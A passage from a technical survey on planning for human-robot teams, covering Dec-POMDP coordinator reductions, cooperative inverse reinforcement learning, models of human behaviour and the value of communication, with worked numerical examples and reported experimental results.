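Here $V_t(\Pi)$ is the most reward the team can expect to earn from step $t$ onwards, and $\Pi'$ is the updated belief. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every joint policy corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected return, and vice versa. The coordinator's best strategy therefore gives the best joint policy.

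Nobody has to build the coordinator, because it uses only common information and each agent can do the calculation on its own. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Zhang, Miehling and Başar, 2019) describes an algorithm that works this way. Every agent builds its own search tree from simulated runs, and all of them use the same random number generator so that the trees are identical. A person can't do this in their head, so they would have to learn the prescriptions beforehand or look them up.

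### What the method saves and what it costs

Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the saving with two controllers that make one decision each. Both see a common signal, each also sees a private signal, and every signal and action has two possible values. A controller's policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals it can see, so each controller has $2^4 = 16$ policies and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common signal separately, comparing 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value, or 32 in all.

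The drawback is that there can be very many prescriptions. An agent with $|A|$ actions and $|P|$ possible pieces of private information has $|A|^{|P|}$ prescriptions. With three actions and four possible pieces of private information, each agent has 81 prescriptions, which gives 6,561 pairs for two agents at a single step.

If the agents share everything, they have no private information, so a prescription is just an action and the method reduces to central control. If they share nothing, the private information is each agent's whole history, and the doubly exponential growth returns. A better conversion would not avoid this growth. Garrido-Merchán notes that an efficient way to turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of manageable size would mean that PSPACE and NEXP are the same class, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. The coordinator is therefore most useful when the agents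 have little private information.

### One round of the two-device example

In the two-device example, the human's only private information is which device is urgent, and the robot has none. The human has four prescriptions and the robot two, which makes eight pairs. The table gives the average reward for each:

| Human's rule | Robot goes to L | Robot goes to R |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to L | 7 | 0 |
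| Always go to R | 0 | 7 |
| Go to the urgent device | 5 | 5 |
| Go to the other device | 2 | 2 |

For example, if the human goes to the urgent device and the robot goes to L, they meet at the urgent device half the time and split up otherwise, for an average reward of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 5$. The best separate plan is to meet at a fixed device. It makes no use of the human's knowledge and earns 7, compared with 10 under central control.

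The reason is that the pair earns 0 when they split up. If they earned $x$ instead, going to the urgent device would earn $5 + x/2$ on average, which is more than 7 only if $x$ is above 4.

Garrido-Merchán finds the same effect in a game where both agents have private information. Two rescuers each choose one of two doors, and a victim is behind one of them. Each rescuer receives a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If the penalty for choosing different doors is 20, the best plan is to ignore the signals and always enter the same door, for an average score of 0. If the penalty is 2, with equally accurate signals, they should follow their signals, for an average of 5.36.

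The table of eight pairs also shows why improving one policy at a time is risky. A common shortcut is to fix one agent's policy, compute the other's best response, then swap roles and repeat until neither changes. Suppose the robot starts by tossing a coin. The human's best response is to go to the urgent device, which earns 5. The robot would now earn 5 at either device, so it has no reason to stop tossing the coin. The procedure can end here, although 7 is available. Mahajan and Mannan warn that such a solution can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint policy.

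### A second round

The human and the robot now play two rounds, with the same device urgent in both. After the first round, each sees where the other went, so their first moves become common information. Neither learns the reward until the end.

The coordinator starts with the second round. Let $b$ be its probability that L is urgent. The best the pair can do in the last round is to meet at the device that is more likely to be urgent:

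$$V_2(b) = \max(4 + 6b,\; 10 - 6b)$$

This is 7 if the coordinator knows nothing ($b = \tfrac{1}{2}$) and 10 if it is certain ($b = 0$ or $b = 1$). It then adds these values to the rewards from the first round:

| First round | Reward in round one | $b$ afterwards | Reward in round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to L | 7 | 1/2 | 7 | 14 |
| Human goes to the urgent device, robot to L | 5 | 0 or 1 | 10 | 15 |
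| Human goes to the other device, robot to L | 2 | 0 or 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Human goes to R, robot to L | 0 | 1/2 | 7 | 7 |

Swapping L and R does not change the totals. The best plan is for the human to go straight to the urgent device, which shows the robot which device is urgent. Compared with a fixed meeting place, this plan earns 2 less in the first round but 3 more in the second, for a total of 15 instead of 14. A central planner would earn 20. If second-round rewards are multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, revealing the device is better only when $5 + 10\gamma > 7 + 7\gamma$, which means $\gamma > 2/3$.

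The result also depends on the reward being hidden. If the robot could see whether the first round had earned 10 or 4, the pair could meet at L, learn from the reward which device was urgent, and earn 7 + 10 = 17 on average.

Even in this tiny game, the coordinator makes fewer comparisons than a direct search, which would have to compare 512 joint policies. The coordinator compares eight pairs of prescriptions in the first round and eight for each of three possible beliefs in the second, or 32 in all.

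### When only the human knows the reward

The two-round game is a small example of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The hidden parameter $\theta$ stays fixed, and both agents see the state of the world and each other's actions at every step, so the human's knowledge of $\theta$ is the only private information.

This makes the coordinator's problem much smaller. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state includes both agents' histories, which get longer with every step. In a CIRL game, it consists only of the world state and $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every CIRL game reduces to a POMDP whose number of hidden states is

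$$|S_C| = |S| \cdot |\Theta|$$

where $|S|$ is the number of world states and $|\Theta|$ the number of possible values of $\theta$. A task with 100 world states and five possible goals has 500 hidden states, however long it lasts.

It follows that some optimal joint policy depends only on the world state, the robot's belief about $\theta$ and, for the human, $\theta$ itself. The robot's belief is a *sufficient statistic*, which means the robot can forget everything else about the past without losing reward. The human can also work out this belief, because the human has seen everything the robot has seen.

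*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) places CIRL in a wider family of problems with one-sided information, where one of two players knows everything the other knows. Researchers had already found that this structure makes planning tractable.

### The office-supplies example

In the office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

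The robot gets no further information after the human's move, so it should act as if $\theta$ equalled $m$, its average under the robot's belief. Ninety paperclips are worth $90m$, while 50 paperclips and 50 staples are worth 50, so the robot should make only paperclips if $m$ is above 5/9. By the same reasoning, it should make only staples if $m$ is below 4/9. If $m$ is between 4/9 and 5/9, it should make 50 of each.

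In the best joint policy, the robot makes more of whatever the human made. The human can therefore add up both agents' output:

- Two staples lead to 90 more, for a total of $92(1 - \theta)$.
- One of each leads to 50 more of each, for a total of $\theta + (1 - \theta) + 50 = 51$.
- Two paperclips lead to 90 more, for a total of $92\theta$.

Staples and the mixture are equally good when $92(1 - \theta) = 51$, which gives $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.446. Paperclips and the mixture are equally good when $92\theta = 51$, which gives $\theta = 51/92$, or about 0.554. The human should make one of each between these thresholds. The robot's responses are consistent with this rule. For instance, after seeing two staples, the robot knows that $\theta$ is between 0 and 41/92, so its average value is 41/184, well below 4/9.

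A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. At $\theta = 0.49$, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would then make 90 staples, for a total of 46.92 instead of 51. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 but gains 4.10 from the robot's output.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that a human who acts as if alone may not be following the best joint policy. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the best joint policy earns about 69.27, compared with 69 when the human ignores the robot. The gain is small because the two rules differ only when $\theta$ is near the middle.

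### Removing the human's decision rules

The reduction shrinks the set of hidden states, but the coordinator still has to choose a rule for the human. Such a rule assigns an action to each value of $\theta$, so there are $|A_{\text{human}}|^{|\Theta|}$ of them. The number of possible actions in the coordinator's POMDP is therefore

$$|A_{\text{human}}|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A_{\text{robot}}|$$

With three actions each and six possible goals, that is 729 × 3 = 2,187.

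Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the planner doesn't need to search through the human's rules. The planner works backwards from the end of the task, so at every step it already has the robot's response to each human action under each candidate plan. Because the human knows both $\theta$ and the world state, the planner can calculate the human's best action for each combination of the two and discard the rest.

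Let $\sigma$ be a plan in which the robot takes action $a_R$ now and, after seeing the human's action $a_H$, continues with plan $v(a_H)$. The value of this plan is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a_H} \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)\; \alpha_{v(a_H)}(s')$$

where $s$ includes both the world state and $\theta$, $R(s)$ is the reward in that state, and $\alpha_{v(a_H)}(s')$ is the value of continuing from the next state. The maximum over $a_H$ does the work of the whole set of human rules. The planner now chooses only among the robot's $|A_{\text{robot}}|$ actions, and Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds the best policy.

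In the two-round game, one possible plan for the robot is "start at L, then go where the human went". If L is urgent, the human can go to L for a total reward of 10 + 10 = 20 or to R for 0 + 4 = 4. If R is urgent, the human can go to L for 4 + 4 = 8 or to R for 0 + 10 = 10. The human's best response is therefore to go to the urgent device in both cases, for an average of 15. The robot has only eight plans to check in this way.

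Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking game. The human wants one of several recipes but cannot tell the robot which. At each step, both agents prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing, and they earn 1 if they complete the right recipe. With two ingredients, the computing times were:

| Possible recipes | Human decision rules | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
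| 2 | 9 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 27 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 81 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the modified method was about 3,500 times faster than the standard method. With three ingredients, it took five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours.

The advantage was smaller for tree search, an approximate method suited to larger games. With four recipes and four ingredients, the modified search earned an average of 0.63 and the standard search 0.43 from the same 30,000 samples. Both results varied considerably between runs. The modified method also works with a human who sometimes makes mistakes, provided the probability of each human action is a known function of its value.

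Larger games are still hard to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes planning over the robot's beliefs as intractable while a task is running, even with this saving. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier studies of assistance games had at most about ten possible values of $\theta$, far fewer than the number of house plans in their Minecraft game.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a more general limit for repeated assistance games in which the assistant sees the human's action before choosing its own. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions for each agent, there are about 30 billion joint policies. No fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best joint policy's reward in the long run, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP, which most experts doubt. This limit comes from the computation alone, because it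 applies even if one planner chooses both agents' policies, and two separate learners would also have to coordinate.

### From the best pair of policies to a real pair

The reduction to a POMDP finds the best joint policy, assuming both agents will follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to programming the human as well as the robot, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that the solution may still help train people to teach robots better.

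In the two-round game, suppose the person starts at L out of habit and goes to the urgent device only in the second round. The robot has agreed to start at L and then go where the person went, so it wrongly takes the person's first move to mean that L is urgent. The pair earns 7 in the first round and 5 in the second, a total of 12 instead of the planned 15.

The calculation also does not determine which policy to use when several are equally good, a question Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to future work. In the one-round game, meeting at L and meeting at R both earn 7, but the pair earns nothing if the human follows one convention and the robot follows the other.

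Agents can easily work out which joint actions are best and still not know which of them to adopt. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) calls this the coordination problem. When the partners have never met, it becomes the problem of zero-shot coordination, which *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes.

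A team with several best joint policies does not always have to agree on one in advance. The two-round game also has two, one where the robot starts at L and one where it starts at R. The human can go to the urgent device each time in both, so the robot can start at either device without telling the human, and the pair still earns 15. In the one-round game, somebody has to name a device beforehand, because the calculation ranks L and R equally.

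## What the robot must assume about human behaviour

A joint policy tells the robot what its partner will do, but only if the partner has learned the policy and keeps to it. Otherwise the robot needs a *human model*, a description of how the person will act. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that the human "is not another actuator that the robot can control". The robot can only estimate the human's policy and choose its own to suit:

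$$\max_{\pi_{\text{robot}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{human}} \sim P}\left[ J(\pi_{\text{human}}, \pi_{\text{robot}}) \right]$$

Here $P$ is the human model, which gives a probability to each policy the person might follow. Once $P$ is fixed, the person becomes part of the robot's surroundings and the robot faces a POMDP, which is usually much easier to solve than a Dec-POMDP. The price is an assumption about people that may be false. The common assumptions are, roughly from the strongest to the weakest:

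| Assumption about the person | What the robot computes |
|---|---|
| Follows the computed plan | The best joint policy, of which it carries out its own half |
| Responds optimally to the robot | The action that turns out best once the person has responded |
| Responds nearly optimally, with random errors | The best response to a range of likely human actions |
| Acts as past data suggest | The best response to behaviour learned from recordings or from watching the person |
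| Adapts to the robot over time | A policy that allows for its own influence on the person |

### Three kinds of mental model

Human models also differ in what the person supposedly thinks about the robot. You, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use three categories from an earlier survey:

- In a *first-order* mental model, the person acts independently and does not consider what the robot might do.
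- In a *second-order* mental model, the person takes the robot into account, so the robot has to reason about the person's reasoning.
- In a *shared* mental model, both have the same expectations and reason in the same way, which makes coordination perfect.

A Dec-POMDP solution relies on a shared mental model, which You et al. consider too strong an assumption for a real person. First-order models fail when the task needs deliberate cooperation. In the two-device example, nobody can repair a device alone, so a person who ignored the robot would have no reason to go to either one. Second-order models avoid both problems but are circular, because predicting the person requires the robot's policy, which depends on that prediction.

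### A person who should follow the plan

Suppose a central planner in the two-device example has received the human's observation and sends both agents to the urgent device, but the human goes to the wrong device with probability $\varepsilon$. A robot that always follows the plan earns 10 if it meets the human there and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is $10(1 - \varepsilon)$.

Now change the rules so that the robot can wait to see where the human goes, at a cost of $d$, and then follow. The two always meet, at the urgent device with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and at the other with probability $\varepsilon$:

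$$10(1 - \varepsilon) + 4\varepsilon - d = 10 - 6\varepsilon - d$$

Each human error reduces the reward by 10 if the robot is committed and by only 6 if it is watching. Watching itself reduces the reward by $d$, so it is better when $4\varepsilon > d$, or $\varepsilon > d/4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a human error. If $d = 0.8$, watching is better when the human goes wrong more than one time in five. The watching robot doesn't need the central plan because it goes wherever the human goes.

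If the robot cannot observe the human, knowing the human's error rate $\varepsilon$ rarely helps. Going to the urgent device earns $10(1 - \varepsilon)$ on average and going to the other device earns $4\varepsilon$, so the robot should keep to the plan and go to the urgent device unless $\varepsilon$ exceeds $5/7$.

### A person who responds optimally

A robot can assume only that the person will make the best reply to whatever it does, without assuming a common plan. It predicts the person's reply to each of its possible actions and picks the action with the best outcome. In the two-device example, if the robot visibly sets off for L, such a person will follow it there even when R is urgent, since a reward of 4 is better than 0. Leading gives an average reward of 7, while letting the human go first gives $10 - d$.

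The best reply depends on what the person knows about the robot, and that knowledge may be wrong. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a person and a robot arm clearing a table. The person puts cups in a blue bin while the robot fetches bottles. Unknown to the person, the robot may knock the blue bin off the table as it reaches for the nearest bottle, and it cannot lift the far bottle while that is full of water. The reward is the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round:

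| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fetch the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fetch both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first the person expects the robot to succeed and only clears cups. In the researchers' model, after seeing the result of the robot's action, the person learns the right response to that action only, with probability 0.9. Over three rounds, fetching both bottles every time earns 0, then $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, then $0.99 \times 4 = 3.96$, for a total of 7.56. Fetching the nearest bottle every time earns 6.78. The robot should therefore fail on purpose in the first round to show the person what it cannot do.

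A robot with a slightly different human model makes a worse choice. Suppose it assumes that a person who learns at all learns the right reply to every action. It fetches the nearest bottle first and both bottles after that, expecting 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. But a person who has only seen the bin fall has no reason to empty the bottle, so the second round earns 0 and the true average is 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6.

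Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both robots with 60 people. The robot with the more modest assumption about learning earned 42% more when it had to infer what the person had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked the person and told the robot. Even the better model overestimated how much people learned, since only 73% knew to empty the bottle after seeing one failure. In simulations of other tasks, the advantage shrank over many rounds because people eventually learn the right replies anyway.

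### A person who makes random errors

People do not always choose the best action, but they tend to avoid very bad ones. A standard way to model this, often called *Boltzmann rationality*, makes better actions more likely:

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')/\tau}}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the expected return after action $a$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of error. When $\tau$ is close to 0, the person almost always takes the best action. When $\tau$ is very high, all actions are about equally likely.

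You and colleagues combined this formula with a way out of the circularity of second-order models. They start by pretending that the human controls the robot too:

1. For each goal the person may have, assume that the person sees both agents' observations and chooses both agents' actions. This turns the Dec-POMDP into a POMDP. Solve it to get the value $Q$ of every joint action.
2. Apply the Boltzmann formula to the joint actions. To get the probability of a human action, add up the probabilities of all the joint actions that contain it.
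3. Take away the person's control of the robot and access to its observations. The person now updates their beliefs from their own observations alone, treating the robot's actions as random draws from the same formula.
4. Store the resulting behaviour as a *finite-state controller*, a kind of flow chart. Each node gives the probabilities of the person's next actions, and the links depend on what the person does and sees.
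5. Combine the flow charts for all the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. Then solve the robot's own POMDP, in which the hidden state includes the person's current node.

In the two-device example, a person who knows that L is urgent and controls both agents assigns a value of 10 to meeting at L, 4 to meeting at R and 0 to splitting up. Under the formula, the human goes to the wrong device about 5% of the time when $\tau = 2$ and about 28% of the time when $\tau = 5$. If watching reduces the reward by 0.4, the robot should watch when the error rate is above 10%, so it commits without watching when $\tau = 2$ and watches when $\tau = 5$.

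As a side effect of this pretence, the model human heads for the urgent device as if the robot also knew which one it was. A robot that can neither see the human nor receive the observation earns only about 5 with such a partner, although the two would earn 7 by meeting at an agreed place. The method suits tasks where the robot can see what the person is doing.

You et al. tested it on such a task, similar to the two-device example but larger. A person and a robot move around a 4-by-3 grid with two broken devices. To repair one, both must be in its cell and act at the same moment, and the person must already have fetched a component from a toolbox. A third device needs maintenance, which the robot can do alone. The robot always sees where the person is, but the person in the model sees the robot only when they share a cell. The person is equally likely to prefer repairing the left or the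 right device first, and the robot does not know which.

The researchers generated 50 pairs of simulated people with $\tau = 0.5$, one person in each pair for each preference. They compared robots that had planned with different human models:

| Robot's human model | Success with simulated people | Success with real people |
|---|---|---|
| A partner who follows the agreed joint policy | 0% | – |
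| One particular pair of simulated people | 3% | – |
| A range of people, $\tau = 0$ | 14% | 16% |
| A range of people, $\tau = 0.3$ | 79% | 81% |
| A range of people, $\tau = 0.5$ | 87% | 75% |

The joint policy failed because the robot's partners had never agreed to follow it. The robots in the second row had planned for one specific person of each type and could not respond well to anyone else. The range of people also had to be described in enough detail. With $\tau = 0.5$ and flow charts limited to 200 nodes instead of 600, success with simulated people fell from 87% to 53%.

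Ten human volunteers played eight rounds with each of three robots in a computer game. They often forgot to fetch a component and had to go back for it. The robot that planned for error-free people ($\tau = 0$) got stuck when this happened, while the other two usually recovered. No volunteer picked the $\tau = 0$ robot as the most comfortable partner.

The 87% is probably an overestimate, because the simulated people in the test came from the same process, at the same temperature, as the robot's human model. The real people had an advantage over the simulated ones because they could see the whole grid. The difference between 81% and 75% is about five rounds out of 80, too few to show which temperature describes people better.

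### A person who acts as past data suggest

Researchers can learn human behaviour from recordings instead of deriving it from the reward. People who do the same job often settle into a few typical strategies, even if many others would work. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) treats the person's type, meaning which of these strategies they follow, as a hidden variable in the robot's planning problem. The robot infers the type from what the person does and chooses its actions accordingly.

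In the Minecraft building game, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds. Two were trained purely to maximise reward. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses, 18 sessions in all. The last three combined imitation with planning, using tree search to look for rewarding actions among those a person would be likely to take. The table gives results for the two reward-based models and for the versions of the others that used all the recordings:

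| Human model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

PPO and AlphaZero are general-purpose learning algorithms. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts real people's actions. The reward-based models predicted people badly and built far too fast. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors added up and it fell behind. Adding planning brought the building pace close to that of real people and made predictions only slightly worse.

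The researchers also trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the reward-based models did worst, and those trained with imitation and planning did best.

AssistanceZero trains an assistant that must choose its actions without knowing the house plan or the person's next move. A neural network predicts both from the history of the game, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible futures. In each simulated step, it picks its own action, draws a human action from the prediction, and estimates the reward by averaging over the house plans it considers possible. Separating prediction from action greatly improved performance. With the imitation model as the partner, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, while assistants trained with variants of PPO, which had to learn prediction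 and action together, built at most 7%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then ran a study with 16 new people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with three assistants: AssistanceZero, a network trained to imitate an expert human assistant, and a human expert. They rated the assistants' helpfulness out of 5:

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
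| Network that imitates an expert | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed others like them. The study shows that a human model learned from five people can work for other people, at least in a game where each person sees their goal on the screen as a transparent blueprint.

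### Learning a person's habits during the task

A robot can also start without any recordings and learn how its partner behaves as they work. Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams*, studied this in a *bandit problem*, where agents repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards. Here each agent chooses half of a joint action, at the same moment as the other, and the reward depends on the pair of choices. Both see what the other chose, but one of them, typically the robot, misses some of the rewards. They measured *regret*, the total reward lost by not choosing the best pair $a^*$ from the start:

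$$R(N) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \big(r_t(a^*) - r_t(a_t)\big)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the pair chosen in round $t$ and $N$ is the number of rounds. A good single-agent method is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having tried it rarely, and picks the highest score. In the naive team version, each agent finds the pair it likes best and plays its own half, assuming that the other will play the matching half. If the human favours meeting at L and the robot favours meeting at R, they split up. In simulations, the naive team's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

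In the partner-aware version, the agent that sees more of the rewards leads and uses the ordinary UCB rule. The follower predicts the leader's next choice by drawing at random from the leader's last $W$ choices, then applies the rule only to pairs that contain the predicted choice. If the leader makes each choice twice in a row and the follower expects the last choice again ($W = 1$), the prediction is right at least half the time, which is enough for the pair to explore the options together. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the regret then grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds at most about the same amount of regret.

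In the human trial, 58 people stacked burgers with a robot, most of them online. The person chose patty or cheese for the first layer while the robot chose tomato or lettuce for the second. Some combinations satisfied customers more often than others, but the robot detected only half of the satisfied customers. Over 20 burgers, teams with the partner-aware robot averaged 2.7 in regret and 13.5 satisfied customers, compared with 3.6 and 12.7 for teams with the naive robot. People also found the partner-aware robot less insistent on bad burgers.

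The proof does not cover these trials, because it requires the human to follow the UCB rule and repeat every choice. Earlier research had found that a different rule, the *knowledge gradient*, better describes people's choices in bandit problems. It makes each choice as if it were the last chance to learn. When Bıyık and colleagues simulated a leader that used this rule, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds for every $W$ they tried. The logarithmic guarantee therefore does not hold for such a leader.

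### A person who adapts to the robot

All these models ignore that people may change their strategy in response to the robot, which the robot can use. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes this with the *bounded-memory adaptation model*. The person follows one of a few strategies and works out the robot's strategy from the last $k$ steps. If the two differ, the person switches to the robot's strategy with probability $\alpha$, called the person's *adaptability*, and otherwise sticks to their own.

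The robot doesn't know $\alpha$, so it treats it as a hidden part of the state and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. Suppose that it considers five values equally likely at first. Each refusal to switch multiplies the probability of a value by $1 - \alpha$:

| Adaptability $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After one refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
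| After two refusals | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |

The chance that the person will switch at the next step falls from 50% to 25% and then to about 17%. The robot keeps to the better strategy while the person is likely enough to switch, and then follows the person's strategy instead.

The experiment took place online and used videos of a robot carrying a table through a door. The table could go through in two ways, one of which gave the robot's sensor a better view. The researchers kept only the 69 people who initially preferred the other way. Each person pressed buttons to turn the table, which did not move if the person and the robot disagreed. By the end, 57% of people had switched to the better way with the adaptive robot, compared with 26% with a robot that had learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them (cross-training). People also rated the adaptive robot as more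 trustworthy than one that never gave in.

In a pilot study with a memory length of $k = 1$, the person and the robot sometimes kept switching to each other's strategy at the same time. When the person then returned to their original strategy, the robot mistook this for a willingness to adapt, because it had followed that same strategy one step earlier. This happened in 23% of the samples. The main experiment used $k = 3$, which described people's behaviour much better, but the number of states grows exponentially with $k$.

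*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) applies the model to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick towards one of two bottles. Only the robot's actions move the arm, so a robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the person. The researchers therefore added a penalty for disagreement to the reward. Reaching the better bottle earned 11 and reaching the other earned 10, while each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32. Four such steps therefore brought a penalty of 1.28, more than the 1 gained by reaching the better bottle.

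In the trial with 51 people, 9 of the 16 who worked with the adaptive robot ended up at the better bottle in the last round. These 16 trusted their robot more than people whose robot always went to the better bottle did, and not significantly less than people whose robot helped with whatever they wanted. Nearly everyone in that last group kept to their first choice.

However, the researchers defined the "better" bottle as whichever one the person had not chosen. The experiment shows that a robot can change people's minds without losing their trust, but not that the robot's choice is better. If the robot has the wrong reward, the same method will lead adaptable people to abandon a good decision.

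### Can a wrong human model be worse than none?

A robot with a wrong model of the human can do worse than a robot with no model. In the version of the two-device example with a central plan, suppose that watching reduces the reward by 0.4 and that the human goes to the wrong device half the time. A robot with no estimate of the human's error rate could always watch, and would earn 10 − 3 − 0.4 = 6.6. A robot that wrongly believed the human never errs would commit to the plan and earn 5. If the human never erred, the first robot would earn 9.6 and the second 10. Compared with always watching, the second robot therefore gains 0.4 when its model is right and loses 1.6 when it is wrong.

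The usual reply is that the robot should plan over several human models at once. Let $p_i$ be the probability it gives to model $i$, and let $\ell_i$ be the amount by which its policy falls short of the best response to that model. Maximising the expected return is the same as minimising the average shortfall, $\bar{\ell} = \sum_i p_i \ell_i$. No shortfall is negative, so if model $i$ is the true one,

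$$\ell_i \le \frac{\bar{\ell}}{p_i}$$

Suppose the robot gives equal probability to a careful human who never errs and a careless one who errs half the time. Committing to an action falls short of the better choice by 0 with the careful human and 1.6 with the careless one, for an average of 0.8. Watching falls short by 0.4 and 0, for an average of 0.2, so the robot watches. Each human has probability 0.5, so the shortfall with either is at most 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If the game repeats, the robot can learn which human it has. After three correct choices in a row, the probability that the human is careless is 1/9, and committing has the smaller average shortfall.

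This guarantee applies only to people the robot has considered. The $\tau = 0$ robot tested by You and colleagues had planned for several ways a person might do the repairs perfectly, but not for a person who forgets the component. It failed in 84% of its rounds with real people. A poor model is not always worse than none, though. In most of the pairings Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the assistant reduced the simulated human's work without leaving more of the house unfinished, although its partner often differed from the one it had trained with.

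Planning for a wider range of human models also takes longer. In tests by You and colleagues on a laptop, planning took under two minutes for error-free people, 38 minutes for $\tau = 0.3$ and 108 minutes for $\tau = 0.5$. Most of the time went into generating the human behaviour. *Probabilistic Decision-Making Models for Multi-Agent Systems and Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, 2023) adds a version that plans each action during the task and needs only a simulator, so it can handle larger problems.

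## Communication between the human and the robot

In the two-device example, if the human tells the robot which device is urgent, the pair earns 10 instead of 7, the same as under centralised control. A message has this full effect only if it is free, complete and instant, which messages between people and robots rarely are.

### Why free messages amount to central control

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) adds messages to a model much like the Dec-POMDP. In each step, the agents first observe the world and send messages, then update their beliefs and act. A message changes what the agents believe but not the state of the world. It arrives instantly and without errors, and everyone knows that everyone has received it.

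If sending messages does not reduce the shared reward, the human and the robot may as well send each other everything they observe. Extra information cannot lower the best achievable return, because a policy can ignore it. After the exchange, both agents have the same history, so each can do the central planner's calculation and carry out its own part of the result. Pynadath and Tambe prove that this kind of communication reduces the problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same class as a POMDP.

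Communication no longer makes planning easier when each message reduces the shared reward. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* shows that working out in advance when to communicate is then as hard as solving the problem without communication. It cannot be easier in general, because if the penalty is large enough, the agents should never communicate, which leaves the original Dec-POMDP.

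### What a message is worth

Suppose the human in the two-device example reports the urgent device in every game. The silent plan, in which both go to an agreed device, earns 7, so the message has to bring the average above that:

| The human's message | Average reward | Better than silence if |
|---|---|---|
| Free, correct and in time | 10 | Always |
| Costs $c$ | $10 - c$ | $c < 3$ |
| Free, but the robot hears it correctly only with probability $q$ | $10q$ | $q > 0.7$ |
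| Free and correct, but arrives after the robot has chosen | 7 | Never |

A free message is therefore worth sending only if it is right more than 70% of the time. The threshold is this high because when the robot mishears, the human goes to the urgent device, the robot goes to the other one, and they earn nothing. If the robot repeated what it had heard and the human went along with it, they would still meet at the wrong device after a mishearing and earn 4. The average would then be $10q + 4(1 - q) = 4 + 6q$, which is above 7 whenever $q$ is above 0.5. Without this repetition, a message that is right 90% of the time and costs $c$ earns $9 - c$ on average, so it is worth sending only if $c$ is less than 2.

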